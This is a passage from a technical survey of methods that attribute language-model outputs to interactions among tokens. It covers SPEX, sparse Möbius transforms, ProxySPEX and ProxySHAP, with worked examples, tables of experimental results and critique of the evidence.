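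The simplest plan is to flip one token at a time. If the bin changes sign, the token belongs to the group. *SPRIGHT* (Li, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) describes the noise-free version of SPEX's parent algorithm, which works this way. But 1,000 tokens require 1,000 shifts, and each shift requires another run through all the masks.

### A code that turns signs into a group

SPEX needs far fewer shifts because each one flips many tokens, chosen using a BCH code. A BCH code is an error-correcting code that adds check bits to a message so that the receiver can correct up to t wrong bits. Here the code gives each token its own pattern of check bits, and a group's pattern is the sum of its tokens' patterns, with 1 + 1 = 0.

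A BCH code with t = 2 needs eight check bits for the six words:

| Word or group | Check bits |
|---|---|
| Her | 11010001 |
| acting | 01110011 |
| never | 11100110 |
| fails | 00011101 |
| to | 00111010 |
| impress | 01110100 |
| never, fails | 11111011 |

Shift 1 flips the words whose first bit is 1, which are "Her" and "never". The four masks now keep {Her, never}, {to}, {Her, acting, impress} and {acting, never, to, impress}. Their outputs are −1, 0, 0 and −1, and the bin changes from 0.5 to −0.5. The eight shifts together give

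−0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −1, −1, 1, −0.5, −1

If we write 1 where the sign differs from that of the unshifted bin and 0 where it matches, we get 11111011, the pattern for the group "never" and "fails". No other group of up to two words has this pattern. The smaller coefficient of "never" changes the sizes of the eight numbers but none of their signs.

For a long text, SPEX identifies the group with the Berlekamp-Massey algorithm, a standard algebraic method for decoding BCH codes, because it cannot compare the bits with every group's pattern. A complete codeword has n bits that mark the tokens in the group, followed by the check bits. SPEX observes only the check bits and fills the first n positions with zeros. These zeros are wrong exactly where the group has a token, so the decoder identifies the group by correcting these errors.

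This explains the condition in the decoding lemma of Kang and colleagues: decoding recovers the group if

(number of wrong check bits) + (number of tokens in the group) ≤ t

With t = 5, the value used in the experiments, a group of three tokens can still be recovered when up to two check bits are wrong, but a group of five can't be recovered reliably if any are. A check bit is wrong when the other coefficients in the bin outweigh the largest one under that shift.

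Converting the values to bits discards their magnitudes, even though a value near zero is only weak evidence of the sign. SPEX therefore also uses a Chase decoder, which tries several bit patterns in order of likelihood and stops at the first that decodes. This can recover a group even when the lemma's condition fails.

### Decode, check, estimate, subtract

Two large coefficients can share a bin, so SPEX draws three independent collections of b sets. Groups that collide in one collection usually fall into different bins in another. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

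1. Decode every bin on the list, which at first contains all bins.
2. Check each decoded group. Its label must match the bin, and the signs it predicts must correlate with the bin's values above a threshold of 0.9.
3. Estimate the coefficient by multiplying the bin's shifted values by the predicted signs and averaging.
4. If several bins decode to the same group, average their estimates.
5. Subtract the group's contribution, with the right signs, from its bin in each of the three collections, and put these bins back on the list.
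6. Continue until no bin gives a new group.

The label check takes little computation, and with 256 bins, a wrong group picked at random has only a 1 in 256 chance of passing. The method is called message passing because estimates go from bins to groups and averages go back to the bins.

In the example, step 3 gives (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1)/8 = 0.75. Subtracting the pair leaves −0.25 in the bin, and the remaining signs decode to "never". The bin with label 00 contains "fails" and the empty group with equal coefficients, which cancel under four of the eight shifts, so those shifts have no sign to read. A second collection with "never" only in A and "fails" only in B puts all four coefficients into separate bins. Once SPEX has found "fails" in the second collection and subtracted it, the empty group is alone in the first collection's bin.

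This example saves no work, because two collections take 72 masks and the sentence has only 64 subsets, but the method does save work on longer inputs.

When the loop ends, the recovered coefficients form the surrogate, and the conversion formulas given earlier turn them into Möbius coefficients or any of the interaction indices.

### What the theory covers

The lemma concerns one bin and does not establish how often a bin in a real model meets the condition, whether the loop finds all the large coefficients, or whether it always ends. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis to future work, so the evidence for SPEX on language models is experimental. If a wrong group passes both checks, subtracting it adds errors to three bins, which may produce more wrong groups.

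Li and colleagues prove that their parent algorithm recovers every nonzero coefficient with a probability that approaches 1 as the problem grows. They assume that the groups with nonzero coefficients are drawn uniformly at random from all 2ⁿ groups, that the coefficients come from a finite set of values, and that the noise is independent. Language models are far from meeting the first assumption, because a random group in a text of 1,000 words has about 500 words, whereas the groups with large coefficients in language models are small and often overlap. Kang and colleagues report that the original algorithm failed on every problem in their paper.

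SPEX takes its number of collections, three, from the theorem for the subtraction process. With three collections, the theorem requires at least 0.41 bins per collection for each nonzero coefficient, so 256 bins per collection would be enough for about 630 coefficients. SPEX found an average of 36 to 370 coefficients per text, depending on the length group.

### Forward passes and running time

SPEX needs about C · 2ᵇ · t · log₂(n) forward passes, where C is the number of collections. The main experiments use C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. The exact upper bound is C · 2ᵇ · (number of check bits + 1), because SPEX also runs the unshifted masks.

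| Tokens | Check bits | Passes, b = 4 | Passes, b = 6 | Passes, b = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 20 | 1,008 | 4,032 | 16,128 |
| 12–36 | 27 | 1,344 | 5,376 | 21,504 |
| 93–215 | 40 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
| 974–1,992 | 55 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 |

Increasing the input from 12 tokens to 1,992 only doubles the number of passes. The method is wasteful for very short texts, since 11 tokens have just 2,048 subsets and most of the masks are repeats. SPEX fixes all masks in advance, so the passes can run in parallel, but early outputs cannot guide the choice of later masks.

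The remaining computation takes time proportional to 2ᵇ · (n · t · log n + n · b) if t is much smaller than n. If the number of bins is proportional to the number s of large coefficients, and t is proportional to the largest order d, the time is proportional to s · d · n · log n. Listing all groups takes at least on the order of nᵈ time. The estimate for SPEX excludes the forward passes, which usually take longer than everything else. It also covers only one sweep through the bins, although the number of sweeps needed before the loop ends is unknown.

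### Why not search for Möbius coefficients directly?

Before SPEX, the same group at Berkeley built a similar algorithm for the Möbius expansion. Kang and colleagues call it the sparse Möbius transform in *Learning to Understand*. It also starts with b sets of tokens, but masks every token in any of the chosen sets. A Möbius transform of the outputs again produces bins. Bit r of a group's label is now 1 if the group contains at least one token from set r.

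The algorithm masks more tokens to identify the group in a bin. A Möbius term disappears when any of its tokens is masked, so a bin with a single group either keeps its value or drops to zero. Any other change reveals a collision. Finding the group's tokens this way is a form of group testing, which Robert Dorfman described in 1943 for testing pooled samples of soldiers' blood for syphilis. The algorithm then subtracts known coefficients from other bins, as SPEX does.

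Kang and colleagues prove that, as n grows, about K · n evaluations are enough to recover K nonzero coefficients in random positions. If the groups have at most t tokens, and t grows no faster than n^0.409, about K · t · log n evaluations are enough. On artificial functions with 1,000 inputs and 100 nonzero coefficients, the algorithm recovered all the coefficients.

Real models are harder because their remaining coefficients are small but not zero and act as noise. As with single coefficients, errors accumulate in a Möbius bin and partly cancel in a Fourier bin. If every output has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.25, and b = 8, the error in a Fourier bin has a standard deviation of 0.016. In a Möbius bin it is 1 if the bin's label has four ones, and 4 in the worst case. An AND of three tokens with weight 1 has a Möbius coefficient of 1, which this noise can hide. The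 same AND has eight Fourier coefficients with magnitude 0.125, about eight times the error in a Fourier bin.

Small disturbances stay small because the Fourier terms are orthonormal, meaning that they are uncorrelated over all masks and have the same size. The sum of squared errors in the coefficients therefore equals the average squared error in the outputs. Kang and colleagues write in *SPEX* that the Möbius algorithm fails in practice because it amplifies noise. The earlier paper includes a proof for noisy data, but its noise model leaves out this amplification because it adds errors of fixed variance to the bins after the transform. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* still lists the sparse Möbius transform alongside SPEX as a practical way to handle longer inputs, which looks too optimistic.

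In the Fourier expansion, an AND of d tokens spreads over 2ᵈ coefficients. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore returns to the Möbius expansion and shows why random masks work badly for it. For example, the terms for "never fails" and "never fails impress" differ only on masks that keep the first two words and hide the third. If most tokens stay in the text, such masks are uncommon and the two terms nearly always have the same value. If few stay, masks that keep all the tokens of a large group become exponentially rare.

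The algorithm chooses each mask based on earlier outputs. The output for the full text is the sum of all the Möbius coefficients. Masking a set of tokens splits this sum into two parts, one for the groups that contain a masked token and one for the groups that do not. The algorithm discards any part that sums to zero and keeps splitting the others until each covers a single group. For s nonzero groups of up to d tokens, this takes on the order of s · d · log(n/d) evaluations, close to the theoretical minimum.

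But the method works only if outputs are exact and nonzero coefficients don't cancel within a part. In a language model, almost no part would sum to exactly zero, so the algorithm could discard very little. Erginbas and colleagues tested the method on networks from digital circuits and cell metabolism, and left noise as an open problem.

### Fitting all Fourier terms with the LASSO

If the text is fairly short and the groups are small, all the groups can be listed. For example, 64 sentences have 43,745 groups of up to three. For such inputs, Kang and colleagues suggest skipping the bins and fitting the Fourier terms of all the groups with the LASSO. They found that this typically gave a higher R² than Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, which use Möbius terms, and they attribute this to the properties of the Fourier transform. Without a penalty and with equal weights, both kinds of terms would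 give the same surrogate, so the difference must come from the penalty, the weights or how the solver handles correlated terms.

The usual solver is coordinate descent, which updates one coefficient at a time while holding the others fixed. For each term, it multiplies the term's sign by the output that the other terms leave unexplained, and averages this product over the masks. It then moves the average towards zero by λ (the strength of the penalty) divided by twice the number of masks, stopping at zero if it would cross it, and uses the result as the new coefficient. It cycles through the terms until the coefficients stop changing.

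Approximate message passing instead updates all the coefficients together, then recomputes the unexplained output with a correction for the previous update's effect. It can be much faster, and the SPEX code includes it. Kang and colleagues suggest that a more refined version of SPEX would choose between the LASSO and the bins based on n and d.

### Results on reviews and reading comprehension

The main tests used three datasets:

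- Sentiment: 160 film reviews of 8 to 2,047 words, rated by DistilBERT, with words as units.
- HotpotQA: 100 questions with 8 to 127 sentences of context, answered by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with sentences as units.
- DROP: 100 questions that require operations such as counting or adding facts in a passage, answered by the same Llama model, with words as units.

The table gives the average R² on random test masks, with b = 8. The single-token column gives the better score of two methods, the Banzhaf value and LIME, which fits a sparse additive surrogate. The last column gives the score of the best index that lists all groups, where Kang and colleagues could run one.

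| Dataset and length | SPEX | Single tokens | All groups up to a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 (order 4) |
| Sentiment, 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 (order 2) |
| Sentiment, 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (order 2) |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 (order 4) |
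| HotpotQA, 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 (order 3) |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 (order 2) |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

SPEX beats single-token scores at every length, though by only 0.04 on DROP passages of 256 to 511 words. Faith-Banzhaf, which lists every group up to a set size, fits better than SPEX on HotpotQA questions of 16 to 63 sentences but needs many more terms. With 31 sentences there are 4,992 groups of up to three, while SPEX used 96 coefficients on average for questions of 16 to 31 sentences. SPEX is most clearly useful on inputs too long to list even the pairs in reasonable time.

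The results for the shortest and longest inputs need some caution. For 8 to 11 tokens, SPEX evaluates practically the whole table, so a good fit there is little evidence that it can search well. The standard DistilBERT reads at most 512 tokens, so unless Kang and colleagues modified it, words beyond that limit could not affect the output. The longest reviews would then test whether SPEX can ignore irrelevant words, but not whether it can explain a model that uses the whole review.

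Kang and colleagues also tested whether the surrogate can be used to find influential tokens. They selected the r tokens whose removal it predicted would change the output most, removed them, and measured the actual change relative to the original output. On inputs of 32 to 63 units, SPEX did best on DROP and HotpotQA and about as well as the pairwise indices on Sentiment. On longer inputs, it did better than the single-token methods.

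These effects differ greatly in size. The charts in the conference poster by Kang and colleagues show that removing three to seven words changes the Sentiment output by roughly 100% or more, while removing three to seven sentences changes the HotpotQA output by less than 1%. SPEX's lead on HotpotQA is therefore in finding very small changes, which is weak evidence that it found the sentences the answer depends on.

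A more direct test compares interactions with human labels from HotpotQA, where people marked the sentences needed to answer each question. One question asks on which day of the week a magazine comes out, with the magazine identified only as the one that nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award. The answer requires one sentence that names the magazine and another that gives the day. For each of the ten largest interactions, Kang and colleagues computed the share of its sentences that people had marked, then averaged the ten shares. SPEX's average was higher than those of the third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf indices by 8.8 percentage points with 1,344 masks, 9.2 with 5,376 and 6.2 with 21,504.

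The rates themselves were only around 30% or lower, so people had not marked most of the sentences in the top interactions. The rates are low partly because of how they are measured. If a question has two marked sentences, only three groups consist entirely of marked sentences, so even a perfect list of ten interactions would score at most 77%. In one case with 128 sentences, the largest third-order interaction was exactly the three marked sentences, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

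The labels also lack structure. Sanchez and Yu (2026) point out in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that people marked which sentences mattered, but not which of them work together. Yu is a co-author of *SPEX*, which makes the paper's mixed verdict notable. It gives SPEX partial credit for faithfulness, comparison with human knowledge and transfer to other settings, but none for a shared understanding among the people who use the results or for predictions that later experiments confirmed.

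### Small budgets and outputs that are not sparse

SPEX loses much of its advantage when forward passes are scarce. Kang and colleagues report that it often beat single-token methods even with b = 4. But in *ProxySPEX*, Butler and colleagues gave every method between 2 and 8 times n · log₂(n) masks, and SPEX was competitive with a single-token LASSO only near the upper end of that range. For 64 sentences, the lower end is 768 masks. With three collections and t = 5, that allows four bins per collection, so collisions are almost unavoidable. The ProxySPEX method matches SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the forward passes.

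More bins help only if the output is sparse, and Kang and colleagues say that SPEX can fail when it is not. Suppose a model gives an answer only if ten particular facts are all present. This AND function has 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size, or about four for each of 256 bins, so no coefficient stands out and the signs do not reliably identify any one group. Random masks keep all ten facts only once in 1,024 times, so a surrogate that missed the rule would still predict nearly every output correctly.

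Even without interactions, an output can be too dense for SPEX. If each of 1,024 words adds the same small amount to a score, there are again about four equal coefficients per bin. SPEX would probably recover only some of them, while an ordinary additive fit with the same masks would recover them all. This second failure would show up as a low R² on fresh masks. Comparing SPEX with an additive fit would then show whether the model or the search caused it.

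## Fitting decision trees to masked outputs and reading interactions from them

SPEX needs tens of thousands of forward passes for a text of a few hundred words, which is practical for DistilBERT but takes a lot of compute for a large model. Butler and colleagues noticed that, in the coefficients SPEX recovered, large interactions among many tokens usually come with large interactions among subsets of those tokens. Their method, ProxySPEX, relies on this pattern, which SPEX's search does not use. ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the masked outputs and reads the interactions from the trees.

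### Large interactions come with large subsets

The direct subset rate measures the pattern. It starts from a list of the groups with the k largest Fourier coefficients. A direct subset of a group is what remains after removing one token. The rate is

DSR = (1/k) · sum of (direct subsets of T on the list) / |T| over all groups T on the list

where the empty group counts as 1. Suppose the list contains the empty group, "never", "fails" and the pair "never, impress". The pair has only one of its two direct subsets on the list, so the rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 7/8.

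Butler and colleagues took 20 film reviews rated by DistilBERT and 20 captioned images scored by CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture and a text match. They ran SPEX on each until R² exceeded 0.9. The direct subset rate stayed above 80% for every list length they tried.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a single token counts fully whenever the empty group is on the list. A list of the empty group, 60 single tokens and 39 pairs would reach 80.5% even if each pair had only one of its tokens on the list. The paper's staircase rate is more informative. It is the share of groups that can be built from the empty group by adding one token at a time, with every intermediate group also on the list, and it was close to 100%. A stricter rate, which requires every subset to be on the list, fell somewhat as the list got longer.

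The Fourier expansion also contributes to the apparent hierarchy, because a single AND rule spreads equally over the coefficients of all subsets of its inputs. A model that follows AND and OR rules will therefore look hierarchical in this expansion even if no smaller group has an effect by itself. So the finding is good evidence that these outputs are not made of parities, but weak evidence that the models build large interactions out of small ones. It also comes from two fairly small models, neither of which generates text.

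### Boosted trees as a loss minimiser

A regression tree predicts the output by testing one token at a time, for example whether the mask keeps "never". Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the average output of the masks that reach it. The standard algorithm for fitting the tree is greedy. At each node it tries every token and splits on the one that lowers the squared error most, without checking whether a worse split now would allow a better one later.

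Gradient boosting adds up many small trees:

1. Start with a surrogate v̂ that always returns the average output.
2. Compute the residual r(S) = v(S) − v̂(S) for every evaluated mask.
3. Fit a small tree t to the residuals.
4. Replace v̂ with v̂ + η · t, where η is the learning rate, often 0.1 or less.
5. Return to step 2 until the surrogate has the chosen number of trees.

The loss is the sum of squared residuals. Its derivative with respect to the prediction v̂(S) is −2r(S), so the residuals point in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is why the method is called gradient boosting. If adding the whole tree would lower the loss by A, adding η times the tree lowers it by η(2 − η)A, which is 19% of A for η = 0.1. The loss on the evaluated masks therefore never rises. The error on new masks can rise once the trees start to fit noise, so researchers choose the number and depth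 of the trees by cross-validation, which tests each setting on masks left out of the fit.

The two-word example shows why greedy trees suit hierarchies, since a word's small effect leads the tree to the pair's large one. The four outputs have a total squared error of 2.75 around their average. Splitting first on either "fails" or "never" lowers it by only 0.25. But among the masks that keep "fails", the word "never" moves the output from −1 to 1, so a second split on "never" lowers the error by 2.

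Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, prove a general version for a function of n on-off inputs of which only s matter. Their condition, the merged staircase property, is that the groups with nonzero Fourier coefficients can be ordered so that each adds at most one input that no earlier group contains. A greedy tree needs a number of samples proportional to 2^s · log n if the property holds and the coefficients do not cancel by coincidence, but the number grows exponentially with n if the property fails.

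The positive result covers single trees, and the negative one also covers random forests, which average many independently grown trees. Neither covers boosted trees, but in experiments Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees fitted an artificial hierarchical function and real film reviews much better than random forests, small neural networks or the LASSO.

### ProxySPEX, with a tree worked by hand

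ProxySPEX has four steps:

1. Draw random masks that keep each token with probability 1/2, and run the model on them.
2. Fit boosted trees to the outputs. Five-fold cross-validation chooses among 500, 1,000 or 5,000 trees, a maximum depth of 3, 5 or no limit, and a learning rate of 0.01 or 0.1.
3. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients and keep only the largest.
4. Optionally, refit the remaining coefficients to the recorded outputs by regression, if this lowers the cross-validation error.

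Only the first step runs the model. The masks also don't need the special structure that SPEX requires, so a researcher can reuse random masks from an earlier experiment.

The conversion in step 3 works from the leaves upwards. A leaf with value c has a single coefficient, c, for the empty group. At a node that splits on token i, let M(T) be the coefficients of the branch where i is masked and K(T) those of the branch where i is kept. The node then has

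F(T) = (M(T) + K(T)) / 2

F(T with i) = (M(T) − K(T)) / 2

The coefficients of a sum of trees are the sums of their coefficients.

Suppose the greedy algorithm stops after the two splits described above. The tree has three leaves:

- "fails" masked: −0.5, the average of the outputs 0 and −1
- "fails" kept, "never" masked: −1
- both kept: 1

At the lower node, the coefficient is (−1 + 1)/2 = 0 for the empty group and (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 for "never". Combining these with the leaf value of −0.5 gives the coefficients of the whole tree.

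| Group | Calculation | Tree | True coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (−0.5 + 0)/2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| fails | (−0.5 − 0)/2 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| never | (0 − 1)/2 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| never, fails | (0 + 1)/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The tree detects the pair's interaction but underestimates it, because it predicts the same value for two masks on which the transformer's outputs differ. Splitting the first leaf on "never" would make all four coefficients exact.

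A tree of depth d has up to 2^d leaves, and each leaf can contribute to 2^d groups, so the conversion can produce up to 4^d coefficients per tree. Each coefficient belongs to a group of at most d tokens, regardless of the number of trees. Limiting the depth to 3 therefore also limits the interactions to order 3.

For film reviews and captioned images, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set. That is a short list for a 500-word text, but still a long one to read. Sanchez and Yu consider complex Boolean interactions of this kind still hard for researchers to interpret, and Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to understand than single-token scores.

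### Accuracy, passes and running time

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and the LASSO using the budgets given earlier, α · n · log₂(n) masks with α = 2, 4, 6 or 8. For a 256-word review, this is 4,096 to 16,384 masks. The inputs were film reviews and DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches.

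On average across these datasets, ProxySPEX's R² on fresh masks was about 15% to 25% higher than that of a LASSO with only single-token terms. The gap widened with α because the LASSO stopped improving. A LASSO that also included pairs would have been a stronger baseline. With 64 sentences, it would have only 2,081 terms, few enough to fit easily.

In tests on film reviews and captioned images, the tree-based method needed roughly a tenth as many forward passes as SPEX. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees takes time and these models run quickly. With a large language model, the forward passes would take up most of the time, so the speedup should be closer to tenfold if the reduction in passes is as large.

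Butler and colleagues also ran the token-removal test from the SPEX study. With single-token weights, choosing the r tokens to remove only takes sorting, but with interactions it requires searching over all subsets of size r. They convert the coefficients into Möbius terms, give each term a variable that is 1 if all its tokens are kept and 0 otherwise, and pass the problem to an integer-programming solver. At α = 8, the tokens ProxySPEX found were more influential than the LASSO's on every dataset, with effects over 20% larger overall. SPEX beat the LASSO only on film reviews.

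### Reading an index directly from the leaves

ProxySHAP, introduced by Thies and colleagues in May 2026, also fits boosted trees but doesn't use Fourier coefficients. Each leaf is a function that returns a constant if the mask keeps certain tokens and hides certain others, and 0 otherwise. The interaction indices of such a function have closed formulas, and because the indices are linear, the algorithm can sum them over all leaves.

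Take a group T whose tokens all appear on the path to a leaf. Let u be the number of tokens of T that must be masked to reach the leaf. Among the other tokens on the path, a must be kept and b must be masked. The leaf then adds

- to the Shapley interaction index: (−1)^u · c / [(a + b + 1) · C(a+b, a)]
- to the Banzhaf interaction index: (−1)^u · c / 2^(a+b)

The factor after c is the weighted share of contexts in which the other tokens on the path have the status the path requires. If any token of T is missing from the path, the leaf adds nothing, because that token cannot affect whether a mask reaches the leaf.

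In the three-leaf tree, the path to the leaf at −0.5 does not include "never", so this leaf adds nothing to the pair's score. The leaf at −1 has u = 1 and adds +1, and the leaf at 1 also adds +1. The pair's score is therefore 2, four times its Fourier coefficient of 0.5. For "fails" alone, the three leaves add 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so its Shapley value in the tree is 0.5.

Scoring one group takes a single pass over the leaves, so the running time is polynomial in the size of the tree. A tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 leaves but can have about a million Fourier coefficients. On nine tabular datasets, the new extraction was between 2 and more than 10,000 times faster than the Fourier route, except for groups of three in trees of depth 3, where the Fourier route was sometimes slightly faster. The speedup matters little for a large language model, because extraction takes a small part of the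 total time when each forward pass is slow.

The gain in accuracy may matter more. ProxySPEX discards small coefficients to keep the later steps manageable. The version that Thies and colleagues tested keeps enough coefficients to cover 95% of the sum of squares. Discarding the rest hardly affects R², but many small coefficients can add up to a noticeable part of a Shapley interaction score. On one dataset with 85 features, raising the cutoff to 99.9% still discarded over 48% of the coefficients and brought no substantial improvement.

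### Correcting the trees with their own residuals

A score computed exactly from the trees can still be wrong for the model. The three-leaf tree was fitted to all four outputs, but it gives the pair a score of 2 when the true value is 3. If the depth, the number of trees or a penalty prevents an exact fit, evaluating every remaining mask does not remove the error. An estimator based on trees alone is therefore not consistent in general.

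Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, proposed a remedy for single-token scores, and ProxySHAP extends it to groups. Because the indices are linear,

score for v = score for v̂ + score for the residual v − v̂

The algorithm computes the first term exactly from the leaves. It estimates the second by applying SHAP-IQ's weighted average to the residuals instead of the outputs, which requires no extra forward passes. When the sample includes all 2ⁿ subsets, the second term is also exact, so the sum equals the true index no matter how poorly the trees fit.

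In the example, the residuals are 0.5 with neither word, −0.5 with "never" alone, and 0 for the other two masks. The joint effect in these residuals is 0 − (−0.5) − 0 + 0.5 = 1, and adding the tree's joint effect of 2 gives 3. If each draw picks one of the four masks at random, using the residuals instead of the raw outputs also reduces the variance of a single-draw estimate from 3 to 1.

A consistent estimate can still be biased when the sample is small. If the same masks are used to train the trees and to correct them, the residuals are too small. In the extreme case, the trees reproduce every sampled output, so the residuals are zero and any errors on other masks go uncorrected. Witter and colleagues avoid this with cross-fitting. They divide the masks into ten parts, train on nine, correct with the tenth, and average over the ten choices of held-out part. In their tests with trees, reusing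 the masks typically gave an error 1.8 times as large as cross-fitting did.

Thies and colleagues use the same masks to train the surrogate and to compute the correction, because separating them made their interaction scores worse. But they compared reuse with a single division into two sets, which leaves fewer masks for each step. Cross-fitting trains each surrogate on 90% of the masks and still uses every mask for the correction, so their result is not evidence against cross-fitting.

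### When the correction adds more noise than it removes

The correction is a SHAP-IQ estimate, so the variance bound mentioned earlier applies to it. Thies and colleagues assume that the algorithm first draws a subset size at random from 0 to n and then a random subset of that size. For K masks and a group of k ≥ 2 tokens,

variance ≤ constant · (largest absolute residual)² · n^(k−1) / K

For single tokens, log n replaces n^(k−1). A matching lower bound shows that the growth rate cannot be improved in general.

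The growth comes from rare masks with large weights. For a pair, the text with only those two tokens masked has a weight of 1/(n−1) in the Shapley interaction index, but the chance of drawing it is only 2/[(n+1)·n·(n−1)]. When it is drawn, the estimator multiplies its residual by n(n+1)/2, which is 105 for 14 tokens and 5,050 for 100.

The theorem assumes a fixed surrogate, so it does not strictly apply when the trees are fitted to the same masks, as Thies and colleagues acknowledge. Their results on 32 tabular datasets are still consistent with it. For pairs, the correction helped with up to 90 features if the sample was large enough. For triples, it made the scores worse above 30 features, even with large samples.

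Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction when n is below 30, or when K is much larger than n^(k−1). The second condition is too lenient for pairs. With 100 tokens, it requires only that the number of masks be much larger than 100, which is true of nearly any experiment, yet for medium-sized inputs the correction helped only above 10,000 masks. The first condition is safer. For a text of several hundred words, following it means using the trees without a correction and giving up consistency.

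### Fifty-four datasets, one of them text

Across 54 datasets, Thies and colleagues report lower errors, often by orders of magnitude, for ProxySHAP than for ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, the regression that fits one interaction order at a time. KernelSHAP-IQ was still better for pairs on some datasets with about 30 features and a large budget. In the comparison with ProxySPEX, both methods use the same trees with default settings, which isolates the effect of the extraction but leaves out the tuning in the published ProxySPEX.

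Of the 54 datasets, 46 are tabular, five consist of images and two of molecules. In the only language task, DistilBERT rates film reviews of 14 tokens each. Thies and colleagues state that the advantage also holds for language and vision transformers, but this task doesn't test the method on long texts.

A separate experiment tested CLIP on 200 captioned images, each with 10 to 30 text tokens and about 60 to 72 text tokens and image patches in total. The true scores are unknown at this size, so the experiment evaluated each method by inserting and deleting tokens and patches in order of their estimated scores and recording how the output changed. ProxySHAP without the correction did better than both ProxySPEX and a linear regression. Adding the correction made it about ten times slower and no more accurate.

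Another weakness is that in 24 of the datasets, including all but one of those with more than 25 features, the model to be explained is itself a set of boosted trees. Boosted trees are naturally good at imitating other boosted trees, so these results may be biased, as Thies and colleagues mention. For language models with hundreds of tokens, the R² tests of ProxySPEX are still the better evidence.

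In the benchmark, 2,000 trees of depth 3 scored better than the default of 100 trees of depth 6 when there were few masks or many features. Deeper trees became useful only as the number of masks grew.

### When large interactions have no large subsets

Suppose the output is 1 when masking keeps both or neither of two particular tokens, and −1 when it keeps exactly one. The only nonzero Fourier coefficient of this pure parity function is the pair's, so it is about as easy as a function can be for SPEX. But a greedy tree gains nothing by splitting on either token, because the average output is still 0 on both sides. In a finite sample, the tree splits on whichever token correlates with the output by chance.

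A bound from Tan and colleagues implies that a single greedy tree fit to 10,000 random maskings of a 100-token text leaves at least 69% of the variation unexplained on average. A LASSO over all single tokens and pairs would easily find the interacting pair.

Boosting is more likely to succeed because it grows many trees. If one of them happens to split on the first token, the second token accounts for all the variation within that branch, so the next split should be on the second token. Finding a parity of five tokens takes four such chance splits on the same path. This is consistent with a simulation by Butler and colleagues, in which boosted trees poorly fitted a function made up of ten random groups of five tokens with no smaller terms. ProxySHAP's correction would still work for a short text, but if the trees contribute nothing, the method reduces to plain SHAP-IQ and is just as noisy.

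Another option is a less greedy tree. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) describes an algorithm that judges each candidate split by how well a greedy tree grown after it would do. The paper proves that on some data this algorithm is almost always right while a purely greedy tree is barely better than guessing. The algorithm helps with the two-token parity because a tree that has already split on one token will split on the other next. It takes more computation than a purely greedy method because it grows a trial tree for every candidate split.

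Exact parities are probably rare in language, since they require all the smaller effects to cancel. "Never fails" comes fairly close, with a pair coefficient three times as large as that of either word, and the greedy tree still found the interaction. But when the smaller effects are weak, the tree needs more masks. Tan and colleagues show that if the tree can find a large interaction only through a single-token coefficient of size α, the number of masks must grow at least in proportion to 1/α², up to a limit that is exponential in n. Halving the coefficient can thus quadruple the number of masks needed.

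As with SPEX, a low R² on fresh masks reveals the problem. If SPEX or a LASSO over pairs then fits the same text well, the missing hierarchy is the likely cause. If neither does, the output may not be sparse.

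## A surrogate with the form of attention

The surrogates described so far, such as sums of weights, Fourier terms and decision trees, would suit any model that takes masked inputs. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) instead derives a surrogate from the attention mechanism, motivated by a theorem that transformers cannot represent additive models. The surrogate has two scores per token and no parameters for groups, but it still models interactions between tokens.

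### Repeating a token leaves the output unchanged

In an additive model in which "perfect" has a weight of 1.5, one "perfect" adds 1.5 to the output, two add 3 and three add 4.5. The theorem states that a transformer without positional information cannot behave this way. The proof follows an input of k copies of one token through the network:

1. All copies start with the same vector, so they have the same query, key and value.
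2. Every query matches every key equally well, so the softmax gives each copy a weight of 1/k.
3. The attention output is the average of k identical values, which is the same for every k.
4. The feed-forward network therefore receives the same input for every k and returns the same output.
5. All copies leave the layer with identical vectors, so the argument repeats in the next layer.

The output cannot depend on k, but an additive model's output does unless the token's weight is zero. The argument also applies to several attention heads, to models such as GPT-2 in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, and to additive models whose weights depend on position. The only exceptions are constant functions and functions of the first token alone.

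Pérez, Marinković and Barceló had already proved a more general property in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019). Without positional information, their transformer's output depends only on the proportion of each token in the input. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) gives the example of "10" and "1100", which get the same representation.

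### Gaps between the theorem and real models

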